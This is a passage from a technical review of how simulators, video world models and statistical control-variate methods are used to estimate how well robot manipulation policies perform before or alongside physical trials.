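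Ranawaka and colleagues tested only three policies on each of the harder tasks, so even a correlation above 0.9 is weak evidence. The study also doesn't show whether the simulator can predict individual trials, because they matched the range of starting positions but deliberately didn't match each simulated start to a physical one.

Starting the simulated robot partway through a task, for example with the drawer already open, raised the average correlation on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95. Simulated success at storing a marker rose from between 0% and 20% to between 36% and 76%, much closer to the real range of 32% to 60%. But the real robots had to open the drawer first, so the simulated and real success rates measure different things. Starting partway is useful for finding the step that causes failures, but not for estimating the success rate of the whole task.

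### What paired trials add

Hickok matched individual simulated trials with real ones. All but one of the policies had trained only in simulation, and the other combined such a policy with a language model. Each policy ran once in each of 45 simulated layouts and once in its real copy. The operator positioned the real objects by overlaying their simulated outlines on the overhead camera's image.

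The simulator ranked all five policies correctly, but its success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 158 of the 225 pairs, or 70%. Across all policies, 89 of 99 simulated failures were also real failures, but only 69 of 126 simulated successes, or 55%, were also real successes. An engineer could use this simulator to find layouts where a robot will probably fail, but it is much less reliable for finding layouts where the robot will succeed. Differences between policies account for part of this pattern, so the agreement within a single policy may be weaker.

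Some studies measure agreement across tasks instead. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's simulated and real success rates on different tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. Because the study used only one policy, this shows only which tasks the simulator handles well. *LocoManiLab* (2026) ranked three policies in the same overall order in simulation and on a humanoid robot, although their relative strengths on individual tasks differed. It trained the simulated and real versions on different demonstrations, which may explain part of that difference.

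### Why simulated results differ from real ones

**Appearance.** A policy may react to wrong colours or missing shadows that a person wouldn't notice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the MetaFine benchmark, found in simulated tests that a severe lighting change cut one policy's success at grasping a specified part of an object from 80% to 15%. Errors in appearance usually lower simulated success by different amounts for different policies, which can change their ranking. In PolaRiS, one policy did much worse in simulation than its real performance would suggest, perhaps because it had started from a model with no robot training.

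Correcting only part of the scene can make the simulator's ranking of policies less accurate. In SIMPLER's drawer tests, matching the background and the drawer but not the robot raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050.

An earlier version of *PolaRiS* (2025) tried to separate the simulator's errors in appearance from its errors in movement. In the first test, the policy received real camera images while the real arm moved to positions calculated by the simulator, and performance didn't drop. In the second, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands and the simulated arm copied the movements, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. Jain and colleagues concluded that appearance was the main problem. But the first test used real objects and the second scored simulated ones, so some of the drop may have come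 from errors in simulated contact.

**Contact and weight.** A grasp can hold or fail because of a millimetre's difference in shape or a small difference in friction. Simulators usually approximate an object's shape with simpler solid pieces, which can make a hole too narrow or a rim too thick. One sign of this problem is that a policy succeeds at a task on the robot but never in the simulator. In *X2Real*, the policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of physical trials but in none of the simulated ones, although the study doesn't establish that contact was the cause.

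Errors in the simulator can also make a task too easy. The real plastic bin in Hickok's tests was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Weighing the real bin would have revealed the difference.

When engineers can't measure a property precisely, they can vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the motor settings by up to 10%. All the policies did worse, but the correlation with real results stayed at 0.76 or above.

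For tasks that depend on touch, engineers also simulate the sensors in the robot's fingertips. *Tacinf* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 between simulated and real success rates across eight policy variants, or 0.961 without the two that never succeeded. It also compares measured grip forces, because a robot can succeed in both settings while squeezing an object much harder in one.

**Soft objects, liquids and people.** Cloth can fold in many ways, and liquid can splash or cling to a surface. Simulating them takes more computing than simulating rigid objects and requires more material properties, which are hard to measure. All of Jain and colleagues' tasks used rigid objects. Engineers often replace liquid with small beads. This can test whether a robot pours into the right container, but not whether water runs down the outside. Simulated people usually follow a script, while a real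 person may reach for a cup at the same time as the robot. None of the tasks in PolaRiS, SimFoundry or SO-101 Bench tests pouring or working beside a person, so their correlations provide no evidence about either.

**Starting positions.** A robot that grasps a handle near its edge may fail if the handle is a few millimetres further away. A small error in the scan can therefore reverse the outcome of a paired trial. Such errors have less effect on the average over many positions, which is one reason simulators tend to predict success rates better than individual outcomes. For each task, SimFoundry placed every object at 25 positions on a grid. Repeating the same start may add no information, because the simulator can produce an identical rollout every time if the policy's commands don't vary.

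These errors matter even more for estimates of harm. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and physical results in 12 matched cases. The correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule. But the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot. Engineers can therefore use a simulator to find a hazard even when they can't use it to estimate how often the hazard will occur.

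### Physics simulators and learned video models

A physics simulator gives the engineer much more control than a learned video model. If a simulated robot drops a cup, the engineer can reload the same starting state, double the friction and leave everything else unchanged. If the cup no longer falls, low friction was probably part of the cause. Many physics engines can repeat a rollout exactly from the same random seed, although some that run on graphics cards can't. A video model can also repeat its output this way, but it has no separate setting for friction, and changing its input image or text description may alter other parts of the scene.

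The simulator also provides the force of every contact, so a program can check for collisions as well as success. These checks are exact for the simulated scene, but they don't account for errors in the simulated masses or shapes. A video model provides only images, and objects in them may change shape or disappear. When Jain and colleagues ran their policies in Ctrl-World, an open video model, it often made these errors while the robot was handling objects. This made the rollouts hard to score, and the resulting ranking had an MMRV of 0.23.

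Video models are better when physical properties are hard to specify, such as how a crumpled towel bends. A scanned scene is usually better for rigid objects on a table, especially if the engineer wants to know why a policy failed.

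## Running the policy in a learned video world model

With a trained video world model, an evaluator needs only one set of photographs to set up a new test scene, and doesn't have to scan objects or measure friction. But the model may show an object moving even though the gripper missed it, which wouldn't happen in a physics simulator.

### From the first image to a verdict

The evaluator gives the policy the first real images and the instruction. The policy returns a short sequence of movements, and the world model generates the video that the cameras would record while the robot carried them out. The policy then chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle repeats until a time limit. Finally, a person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. In essence, Ma and colleagues write each prediction as

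ôₜ₊₁, …, ôₜ₊ₕ ~ M(o, s, a, l)

where o, s and a are the images, robot positions and actions up to time t, l is the instruction, and h is the number of new images. The symbol ~ means that the model M draws one continuation from many possible ones, so two runs from the same start can end differently.

Google DeepMind's version uses Veo 2, a general video generator. Veo starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result is a clip that fits the starting images and the planned movements. The policy plans one second of movement at a time and a rollout lasts eight seconds, so the cycle of planning and video generation runs at least eight times.

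Researchers also test world models by replaying actions that a robot has already carried out and comparing the generated video with the real one. The policy doesn't choose the actions in a replay, so any mismatch comes from the world model or from chance. When the policy runs in the world model, it reacts to the generated video, and a cup shown slightly out of place can make it reach for the wrong spot. Replay is therefore better at isolating the model's errors, but success in replay doesn't show that running the policy in the model gives a good estimate of how it would perform on a real robot.

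### Making the generated arm follow its commands

A general video generator works from a written description. Given "put the banana in the basket", it will tend to show a banana going into a basket, whatever the policy does. Developers therefore train it further on robot recordings so that it learns to take the arm's planned positions as input.

The form of that input matters a lot. Ma and colleagues trained versions of a small open model, Wan 2.1, and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The version without action input scored 0.158. Supplying the actions through cross-attention, the mechanism such models use for text, raised the score only to 0.162. A version with a side network that processed the actions as an image-like map scored 0.257. The best version received a picture of the planned gripper position, aligned pixel by pixel with the video, and scored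 0.353. Ma and colleagues suggest that information about actions is easily lost among the much larger amount of information about appearance.

A picture of the planned position helps only if the robot is drawn in the right place, which requires knowing exactly where the camera was. Public robot datasets often record the camera's position slightly wrong. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected the camera positions by matching a computer drawing of each robot to its appearance in the recordings. On one large dataset, training and running their model with the corrected positions reduced the average distance between the generated and real grippers from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels.

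Most recent policies use several cameras, so the generated views have to agree. If the overhead view shows a cup on the table while the wrist view shows it in the gripper, the policy receives a combination of images that could never occur. The DeepMind team tiles the overhead, side and two wrist views into one image, and Veo generates them together. This makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

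### Drift over long rollouts

A world model usually learns to continue real video, but in use it soon has to continue video it generated itself. A small error in one clip becomes part of the input for the next, and after enough clips an object may change shape or vanish. If each generated second has a 2% chance of an error that changes the outcome, the chance of at least one such error is 15% over eight seconds, 45% over 30 seconds and 70% over a minute.

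One remedy is to train the model on its own output, but Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboWorld* that this weakens its response to actions. If a cup has drifted left in the generated video, the real recording no longer shows what the next movement would do to it, so the model's input and its training target don't match. Their method, Step Forcing, adds noise to real images and has the model remove part of it. Some training steps use the resulting images, which contain some of the model's own mistakes but stay close to the real scene. Other steps use the noisy real images directly. Removing either kind of image from training made the wrist-camera video less realistic.

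Adding memory also reduces drift, but doesn't stop it. Ma and colleagues gave Wan 2.1 permanent access to the first image, along with a store of recent and older ones. They measured the Fréchet video distance, which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones and is 0 for a perfect match. Between the first and last eight seconds of a 40-second rollout, the distance rose from 197 to 321 without memory and from 35 to 98 with it. By this measure, the end of the rollout with memory was more realistic than the beginning without it, though the distance still nearly tripled.

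### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. The trials tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model, on ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot.

The first comparison used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team made 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving objects, changing the clutter and rewording instructions. Some instructions contained typos, and others were in another language. People scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure. Veo's predictions ranked the eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The scenes resembled those in the training data of both Veo and the policies,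 so this was the easiest case.

The second comparison tested unfamiliar scenes. An image-editing model altered the overhead photograph according to a written request, and another version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. The team made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy, about 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction
- a large soft toy, about 10 to 12 inches in size, as a distraction
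- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep

The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloths more and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though over only a few conditions, and the predicted rates were again too low. Veo's predictions of how the five policies compared were most accurate for the cloths and toys. All the policies did badly with the new objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

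The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot in the video reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training data. A developer who sees this can collect more demonstrations with unfamiliar objects, but with only a low success rate to go on, they might just as easily suspect a weak grip.

In the third part, the team looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes and requests, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to keep only those that met three conditions: the scene contained a hazard, recognising the danger required both the image and the request, and something was ambiguous. For example, the request might be to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe, or a person might be within the robot's reach. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because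 a filter can reject them without running the policy.

In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors on it, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that a world model can reveal real hazards before anyone is at risk. But the study doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear with the props, or how many real hazards the videos missed, so it provides no estimate of how often the robot would do harm.

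The team lists several limits. Veo has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. The system can't yet generate consistent rollouts of a minute or more, video generation is slow, and people had to score every result. The eight policies were also versions of a single model, so the study doesn't test whether Veo can rank policies of different designs.

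### RoboWorld and the RoboArena ranking

Jeon and colleagues compared eight policies and automated the scoring. They trained their world model on DROID, a large set of recordings from the type of robot that RoboArena uses. They then took the first images from real RoboArena trials and ran the policies for 30 seconds from each, producing 4,186 rollouts in total. This took 100 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, or about a minute and a half per rollout. The same number of physical trials would take people about 174 hours, at two and a half minutes of labour each as in the OpenVLA comparison.

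GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. It was instructed to look for generation errors in the wrist view, where they are most common, and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras. A policy that had picked up the right object could still keep some credit if the object later vanished. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real RoboArena leaderboard (95% interval about 0.94 to 0.998). The rank correlation was 0.970, and it fell to 0.922 when GPT-4o could only answer success or failure.

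This is strong evidence that RoboWorld can rank policies over a wide mix of tasks. It isn't evidence about success rates, because RoboArena's leaderboard comes from comparisons between policies. Each policy's score is also an average over about 520 rollouts, so many errors in individual scenes can cancel out. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation was lower with fewer trials.

They also edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. Over 746 such scenes, the correlation with the ordinary leaderboard was still 0.970. They suggest using the method before sending robots to such places, but no robot attempted the tasks there. The result shows that changing the surroundings barely affected the ranking, and this stability would be a mistake if some policies really do cope worse than others in a mine.

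Earlier projects used the same basic loop. WorldGym, from 2025, also used a vision-language model for evaluation, but only to judge whether the robot had succeeded. 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, described its own world model in a 2025 report, *Evaluating Bits, Not Atoms*. The ICML conference lists RoboWorld as WorldArena, which is also the name of a separate benchmark for world models.

### Imagined successes

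In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real gripper closes and misses a piece of fruit. Given the same first image and movements, the world model generates a video in which the gripper picks up the fruit. The video looks convincing, and anyone scoring it would record a success.

WorldOracle replays 335 real recordings in seven world models. The recordings show human hands and two types of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Recordings in which people operate the robot last about two minutes each, and around 40% of the attempts in them fail. Duan and colleagues found that a model could reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still get the outcome wrong, so better action input isn't enough. For example, a model may put the gripper in the right place but wrongly show the fruit rising with it.

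The likely cause is the same shortage of recorded failures that misleads reward models. In successful demonstrations, an object nearly always rises after a gripper closes near it, so the model sees few examples of a gripper closing a centimetre to one side while the object stays on the table. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the result as

p(video | first image, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | first image) × p_residual(video | first image, actions)

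The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is how much the actions change those odds. Suppose success is 19 times as likely as failure given the scene alone, and the actions shift the odds toward failure by a factor of five. The combined odds of success are then 19 to 5, so the model will show a success 79% of the time, even if the actions always fail on a real robot.

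Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias and define it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model shows a success. To measure it, they took successful recordings, kept the first image and changed the actions in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip or releasing the object too soon. They tested 12 versions of robot world models and general video generators, and found the bias in all of them. Larger models were not reliably better at following actions. But nobody ran the altered actions on a robot, and some grasps might succeed even with a tilted wrist. The test would then count a correct prediction as a mistake. WorldOracle avoids this problem by using failures that really happened.

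Yang and colleagues also conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a model follows the actions it is given. Results from Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, seem to contradict this. More than 100 teams entered a public challenge based on the benchmark, and people graded rollouts from their models for outcome and realism. Measures of visual quality had an average correlation of 0.78 with those grades. Part of that correlation is built in, because the grade includes a point for realism. Visual quality may also distinguish working models from those whose video becomes incoherent, without showing which working models reproduce failures accurately.

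Some automatic measures correlated negatively with the human grades. A measure of background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a frozen image is perfectly stable. The correlation was −0.11 for a general vision-language model asked whether contact looked physically realistic. A smaller vision-language model that Ma and colleagues trained on the human grades did much better, giving the same grade as people on 88% of more than 5,000 generated videos.

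### Realistic success rates with the wrong failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures of policies in seven world models with their failures in a reference environment. The policies ran in the full loop, reacting to the generated images. The benchmark includes a real humanoid robot, but the results below come from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. In the main comparison, five policies attempted 20 tasks 50 times each.

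The benchmark divides failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. It calculates the share of all rollouts that fail in each way, then averages the two absolute differences between the reference environment and the world model. Suppose a policy fails at planning in 10% of rollouts and at execution in 30% in the reference environment, while in the world model these rates are 30% and 10%. Its success rate is 60% in both, but the error in failure types is 20 percentage points.

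This error ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points across the seven models. To measure how much difference chance alone produces, Zhang and colleagues ran the reference environment twice from the same scenes, which gave an error of 6.1 points. The world models' errors were therefore far larger than chance would explain.

Policies also failed at different stages in the world models than in the reference rollouts. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference rollouts and failed to place a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks when grasping was the main problem. Over all tasks, the correlation across policies between a stage's failure rate in a world model and its rate in the reference rollouts averaged between −0.12 and 0.10 for the seven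 models, compared with 0.90 between two runs of the simulator.

Even success rates agreed much less than in RoboWorld's test. The best of the seven models, DW05, had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, and two models had negative correlations. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task, using 50 rollouts per policy, then averaged over tasks, whereas Jeon and colleagues compared overall averages, which hides errors that differ from task to task. Chance explains little of the gap, because the repeated simulator runs had a correlation of 0.94. The studies also tested different world models, and a model may do better on real images than on simulated ones.

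The last part of the benchmark tests the world models on small changes to the scene. Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of nearby conditions, such as two positions of an object, between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. They measured the rates again with new random seeds so that lucky results wouldn't exaggerate the changes. They then tested the world models on 60 such pairs.

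In one pair, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The models understated the size of the change in 400 of the 420 combinations of model and pair (95.2%). The best model for each kind of change predicted the direction correctly in only 59% of cases for orientation, 69% for position and 76% for size.

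Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes policies look more robust than they are. A world model could understate the change by predicting success where the policy would really fail in the harder condition, or by predicting failure where it would really succeed in the easier one. The 95.2% figure therefore shows that the models are insensitive to the scene, but it doesn't show that they are too optimistic overall.

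### Teaching a model that grasps can miss

The simplest fix is to include failures in the training data. In the main training set that Duan and colleagues collected for WorldOracle, about 20% of the attempts in each recording are failed or clumsy. However, collecting such recordings takes robot time, which a world model is supposed to save.

Li and colleagues developed DreamTrue to train a world model without new recordings. They take a recorded movement, shift the gripper's end point, and calculate the joint movements needed to reach it. The world model then generates a video of the altered movement. There is no real video to compare it with, but some mistakes are still obvious, such as an object rising although the gripper missed it. People labelled such mistakes in tens of thousands of generated videos, and the team trained a vision-language model on the labels. They then trained the world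 model on altered and original movements, using the vision-language model to reward videos that seemed free of mistakes.

Before this practice, 48% of DreamTrue's videos of altered movements contained an implausible interaction between robot and object, compared with 6% afterwards. Three people judged each of the 160 videos without knowing which model had produced it. GE-Sim 2.0, the best existing model in the comparison, had a rate of 7.5%. The difference between it and DreamTrue is two videos out of 160, which could easily be chance.

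Li and colleagues then tested whether DreamTrue could predict the outcomes of policies. Four policies attempted three RoboTwin tasks in the physics simulator, for a total of 240 rollouts. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World replayed the same actions, and people judged the videos:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
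| Average error in success rate, in points | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Average bias in success rate, in points | +5.4 | +0.4 |

DreamTrue's average error was 5.8 points lower, and most of the improvement came from fewer imagined successes. But this compares two models that also differ in training data, size and action input, so the practice on altered movements may account for only part of the gap. DreamTrue's bias was close to zero only because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out.

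The test used replayed actions, so it doesn't show how well DreamTrue would do if the policies reacted to its images. The labelling model also has only the generated video to work from, so if the arm hides the gap between the gripper and an object, the model may reward a grasp that didn't happen.

### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

Veo underestimated success rates, while many models in the WMBench challenge overestimated them. Ma and colleagues report that their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates, though it overestimated some steps and underestimated others.

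These results are compatible because world models make errors in both directions. A trial that would succeed on the real robot can look like a failure if an object melts or disappears in the generated video, and a trial that would fail can look like a success if the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss. As with a classifier's errors on recorded trials, the net bias depends on the true success rate.

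In the test above, Ctrl-World showed 18.1% of failures as successes and 13.5% of successes as failures. The true success rate was 40%, so the estimate was too high by 0.6 × 18.1 − 0.4 × 13.5, or 5.4 points. If both error rates stayed the same for a policy that succeeded 80% of the time, the estimate would be 7.2 points too low.

In practice, the error rates also vary. Li and colleagues fitted a line to Ctrl-World's results over 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting. The line was about 9 points too high where policies never succeeded and about right where they always did. In longer rollouts, the model has more time to lose an object, so it can show more failures where the policy would really succeed. On tasks that depend on a precise grasp, it can show more successes where the policy would really fail.

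An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction and size of a world model's bias through paired trials on their own tasks, with both weak and strong policies. They can't correct the model's estimate by assuming that world models are optimistic, or by adding the shortfall that another laboratory found.

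## Combining many surrogate results with a few physical trials

An evaluator can use paired trials to correct a surrogate as well as to check it. They run the surrogate in many scenes, run the robot in a random subset of those scenes, and use the differences between the paired results to remove the bias from the surrogate's average. Even if the surrogate's scores are badly biased, the corrected estimate is right on average. If the surrogate also predicts individual trials well, the estimate is more precise than one from the physical trials alone.

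### The control-variate estimator

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,050 scenes at random from the range of interest, runs the simulator in all of them, and runs the robot in a random 50 of them. The robot succeeds in 60% of the 50 scenes. The simulator succeeds in 74% of the same 50 and in 70% of the other 1,000, so the 50 scenes were 4 points easier than the rest for the simulator. If they were also 4 points easier for the robot, the estimate of its success rate should drop from 60% to 56%. Subtracting the 14-point gap between the simulator and the robot on the 50 scenes from the simulator's 70% gives the same answer.

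Subtracting the full 4 points makes sense only if the robot's results follow the simulator's closely. Statisticians call a measurement used in this way a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to robots with an estimator that is in essence

μ̂ = Ȳ + β(S̄ₖ − S̄ₙ)

where Ȳ is the average outcome of the n physical trials, S̄ₙ is the surrogate's average in the same n scenes, S̄ₖ is its average in k other scenes, and β sets how much of the difference to apply. In the example, β = 1 gives 56%, β = 0.5 gives 58%, and β = 0 ignores the simulator.

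When all the scenes come from the same range, S̄ₖ and S̄ₙ have the same expected value, however biased the surrogate is. The bracket then averages zero over repeated experiments, so μ̂ is right on average for any β that the evaluator fixes in advance. Its variance is

Var(μ̂) = σ_Y²/n − 2βρσ_Yσ_S/n + β²σ_S²(1/n + 1/k)

where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the physical and surrogate outcomes, and ρ is the correlation across trials. The first term is the variance of the physical average alone. The second is the gain from the surrogate's agreement with the robot, and the third is the noise that the surrogate adds. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best coefficient,

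β* = [k/(k + n)] × ρσ_Y/σ_S

and substituting it into the variance gives

Var(μ̂) = (σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)]

The surrogate's average error does not appear in this formula, so a simulator whose scores are always 30 points too high works as well as an unbiased one. A simulator with exactly the right success rates but no correlation with physical results across trials, like the one in the earlier constructed example, does not reduce the number of physical trials needed.

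### Prediction-powered inference and the possible savings

Prediction-powered inference is the same method with β fixed at one. Statisticians developed it to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, for example when classifying galaxies from images. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate a coefficient, but a weak surrogate can make the result worse than the physical average alone. From the variance formula, β = 1 helps only if

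ρ > [σ_S/(2σ_Y)] × (1 + n/k)

With unlimited simulation, adding simulated results to the physical trials makes the estimate more precise only if the differences between paired simulated and physical outcomes vary less than the physical outcomes do. If the simulated and physical outcomes have the same variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

The table shows the share of physical trials an evaluator could save without losing precision if simulation were unlimited. The third column assumes equal spread. The last column shows how much narrower the confidence interval would be if the evaluator kept all the physical trials and used the best coefficient.

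| Correlation across trials | Trials saved, best coefficient | Trials saved, coefficient of one | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | none (40% more needed) | 5% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 69% |

With unlimited simulation, the fraction by which pairing reduces the number of physical trials needed is the square of the correlation between simulated and physical results, so a moderately good simulator helps little. At a correlation of 0.6, 64 paired trials would replace 100 ordinary ones. Limited simulation reduces the benefit slightly, and with 1,000 extra simulations, 66 paired trials would be needed.

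The noise ceiling applies here too, and it is low when each trial gives only a success or a failure. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of the scenes and 50% of the time in the rest. Even a surrogate that gave these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.44 with single physical outcomes, and would save 19% of the trials. A simulator with the right probabilities, run once per scene, would have a correlation of only 0.19 and save less than 4%, because its outcomes would also be partly chance. Running it many times in each scene and averaging the results would recover most of the difference.

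Hickok's 225 paired trials with a low-cost arm, described earlier, have a correlation of 0.46. A correlation of that size would save about 21% of the physical trials, and probably less for any single policy.

Reward models can do better, because they score the same rollout that a person judges. Liu and colleagues' success classifier has a correlation of 0.87 with the true outcomes in its 500 test recordings. With that correlation, an evaluator could need up to 76% fewer human verdicts, but would need just as much robot time. The person would judge a random sample of the new policy's own recordings, so the correction would also account for any new kinds of failure.

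### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim, a method that uses prediction-powered inference, on a Franka arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used commercial software to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 other objects from existing libraries. They estimated average scores with 90% confidence intervals, giving partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

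The first policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise. It had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. Each of the 60 paired trials tested one object and averaged the score over five physical rollouts from different positions, so the robot made 300 attempts. In simulation, the team ran 20 slightly different starts around each of the five positions and averaged the 100 results. The robot and the simulator used the same random seed, the number that determines the policy's random choices.

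With these precautions, the correlation was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, the simulations save about a quarter of the physical trials that an interval this narrow would otherwise need. This is consistent with the saving of over 25% that Badithela and colleagues report.

The second policy was π₀, which the team had trained further on seven objects. Each trial was one attempt with one object at one position. Over four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved more than 20% of the trials. More than about 500 extra simulations added little. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot's average score on the remaining positions was 0.98, so almost no variation was left to predict. The paired differences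 had a variance of 0.029, about twice the physical scores' variance of 0.014.

For the diffusion policy, the variance formula predicts an interval 28% narrower, but SureSim's was only 14.4% narrower. A little of this shortfall arises because SureSim doesn't tune the coefficient. Based on the variances that Badithela and colleagues report, the interval could still be about 25% narrower with an untuned coefficient.

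Most of the shortfall probably comes from SureSim's stronger guarantee. Its interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time for any number of trials, as long as scores stay between 0 and 1 and the scenes are a random sample. With the usual approximation, this holds only for large samples. To keep the guarantee, the method has to allow for extreme results that haven't appeared yet. The physical-only interval has the same guarantee, but it only has to allow for scores between 0 and 1, while SureSim has to allow for paired differences between −1 and 1.

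The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same range as the real ones, which Badithela and colleagues could only approximate. In the four-position test of π₀, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the models of the real objects and 0.77 for the library objects, so the correction lowers the robot's average from about 0.83 to 0.78. The lower figure is the better estimate if the real objects were easy examples of kitchen items. But if the library contains different kinds of objects, the correction has introduced an error of about 0.05, which more simulation would not remove.

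### A check against 300 physical rollouts

Xu and colleagues, who built MetaFine, compared the method with a large physical test in which a Franka arm had to grasp an E-shaped object. For each of two policies, they ran 300 physical rollouts as a reference, 1,000 simulations, and three separate sets of 20 paired trials.

| Policy | Reference | Physical trials alone (three sets) | With simulation (three sets) |
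|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π₀ | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6 for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. This is encouraging, but three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, and the 95% interval around the 2.6 points runs from about 1.4 to 16. At a 65% success rate, sets of 20 physical trials should have a standard deviation of about 10.7 points from chance alone. Reducing that to 2.6 would require a correlation of about 0.98, far above the values in Badithela and colleagues' physical tests. The true reduction is therefore probably smaller.

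### Sim2Val on cars and a walking robot

The largest savings come from driving. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. This makes pairing easy because the car drives a road once, and the simulator runs the same driving policy through a copy of the scene. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

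At intersections, the team had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations. The correlation for the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Getting the same precision without simulation would take 807 real drives. Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulations limited the reduction more than their accuracy did. The factor k/(k + n) was 0.85, so even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by at most 85%.

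These measurements suit the method better than a robot arm's successes and failures. A distance varies continuously, so it gives more information than a pass or a fail, and a car following a recorded road probably behaves more consistently from run to run than a gripper touching an object.

The method barely helped with a four-legged walking robot. The team used 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations to measure how far the robot's speed strayed from the commanded speed over two seconds. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%.

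Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate, so its variance was only 6% lower than that of the 200 physical trials alone. The improvement is therefore equivalent to about 6% more real tests. The team reports 38% because it compares 200 ordinary trials with 145 paired ones and leaves out the pairs used for training.

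Such a mapping helps only if the higher correlation outweighs the loss of the pairs used to train it. When the original correlation is near zero and a quarter of the pairs go into training, the new correlation has to exceed 0.5 to improve the estimate, even with unlimited simulation. Training on data from related situations avoids this loss. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which other cars don't react to predict the results of a more computationally demanding one in which they do. For one measure in scenes near long vehicles, the original correlation was 0.79, and 350 pairs could replace 715 runs of the more demanding simulation. A mapping trained partly on other types of scene raised the correlation to 0.83 and reduced the number of pairs needed to 303.

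### The dispute over small samples

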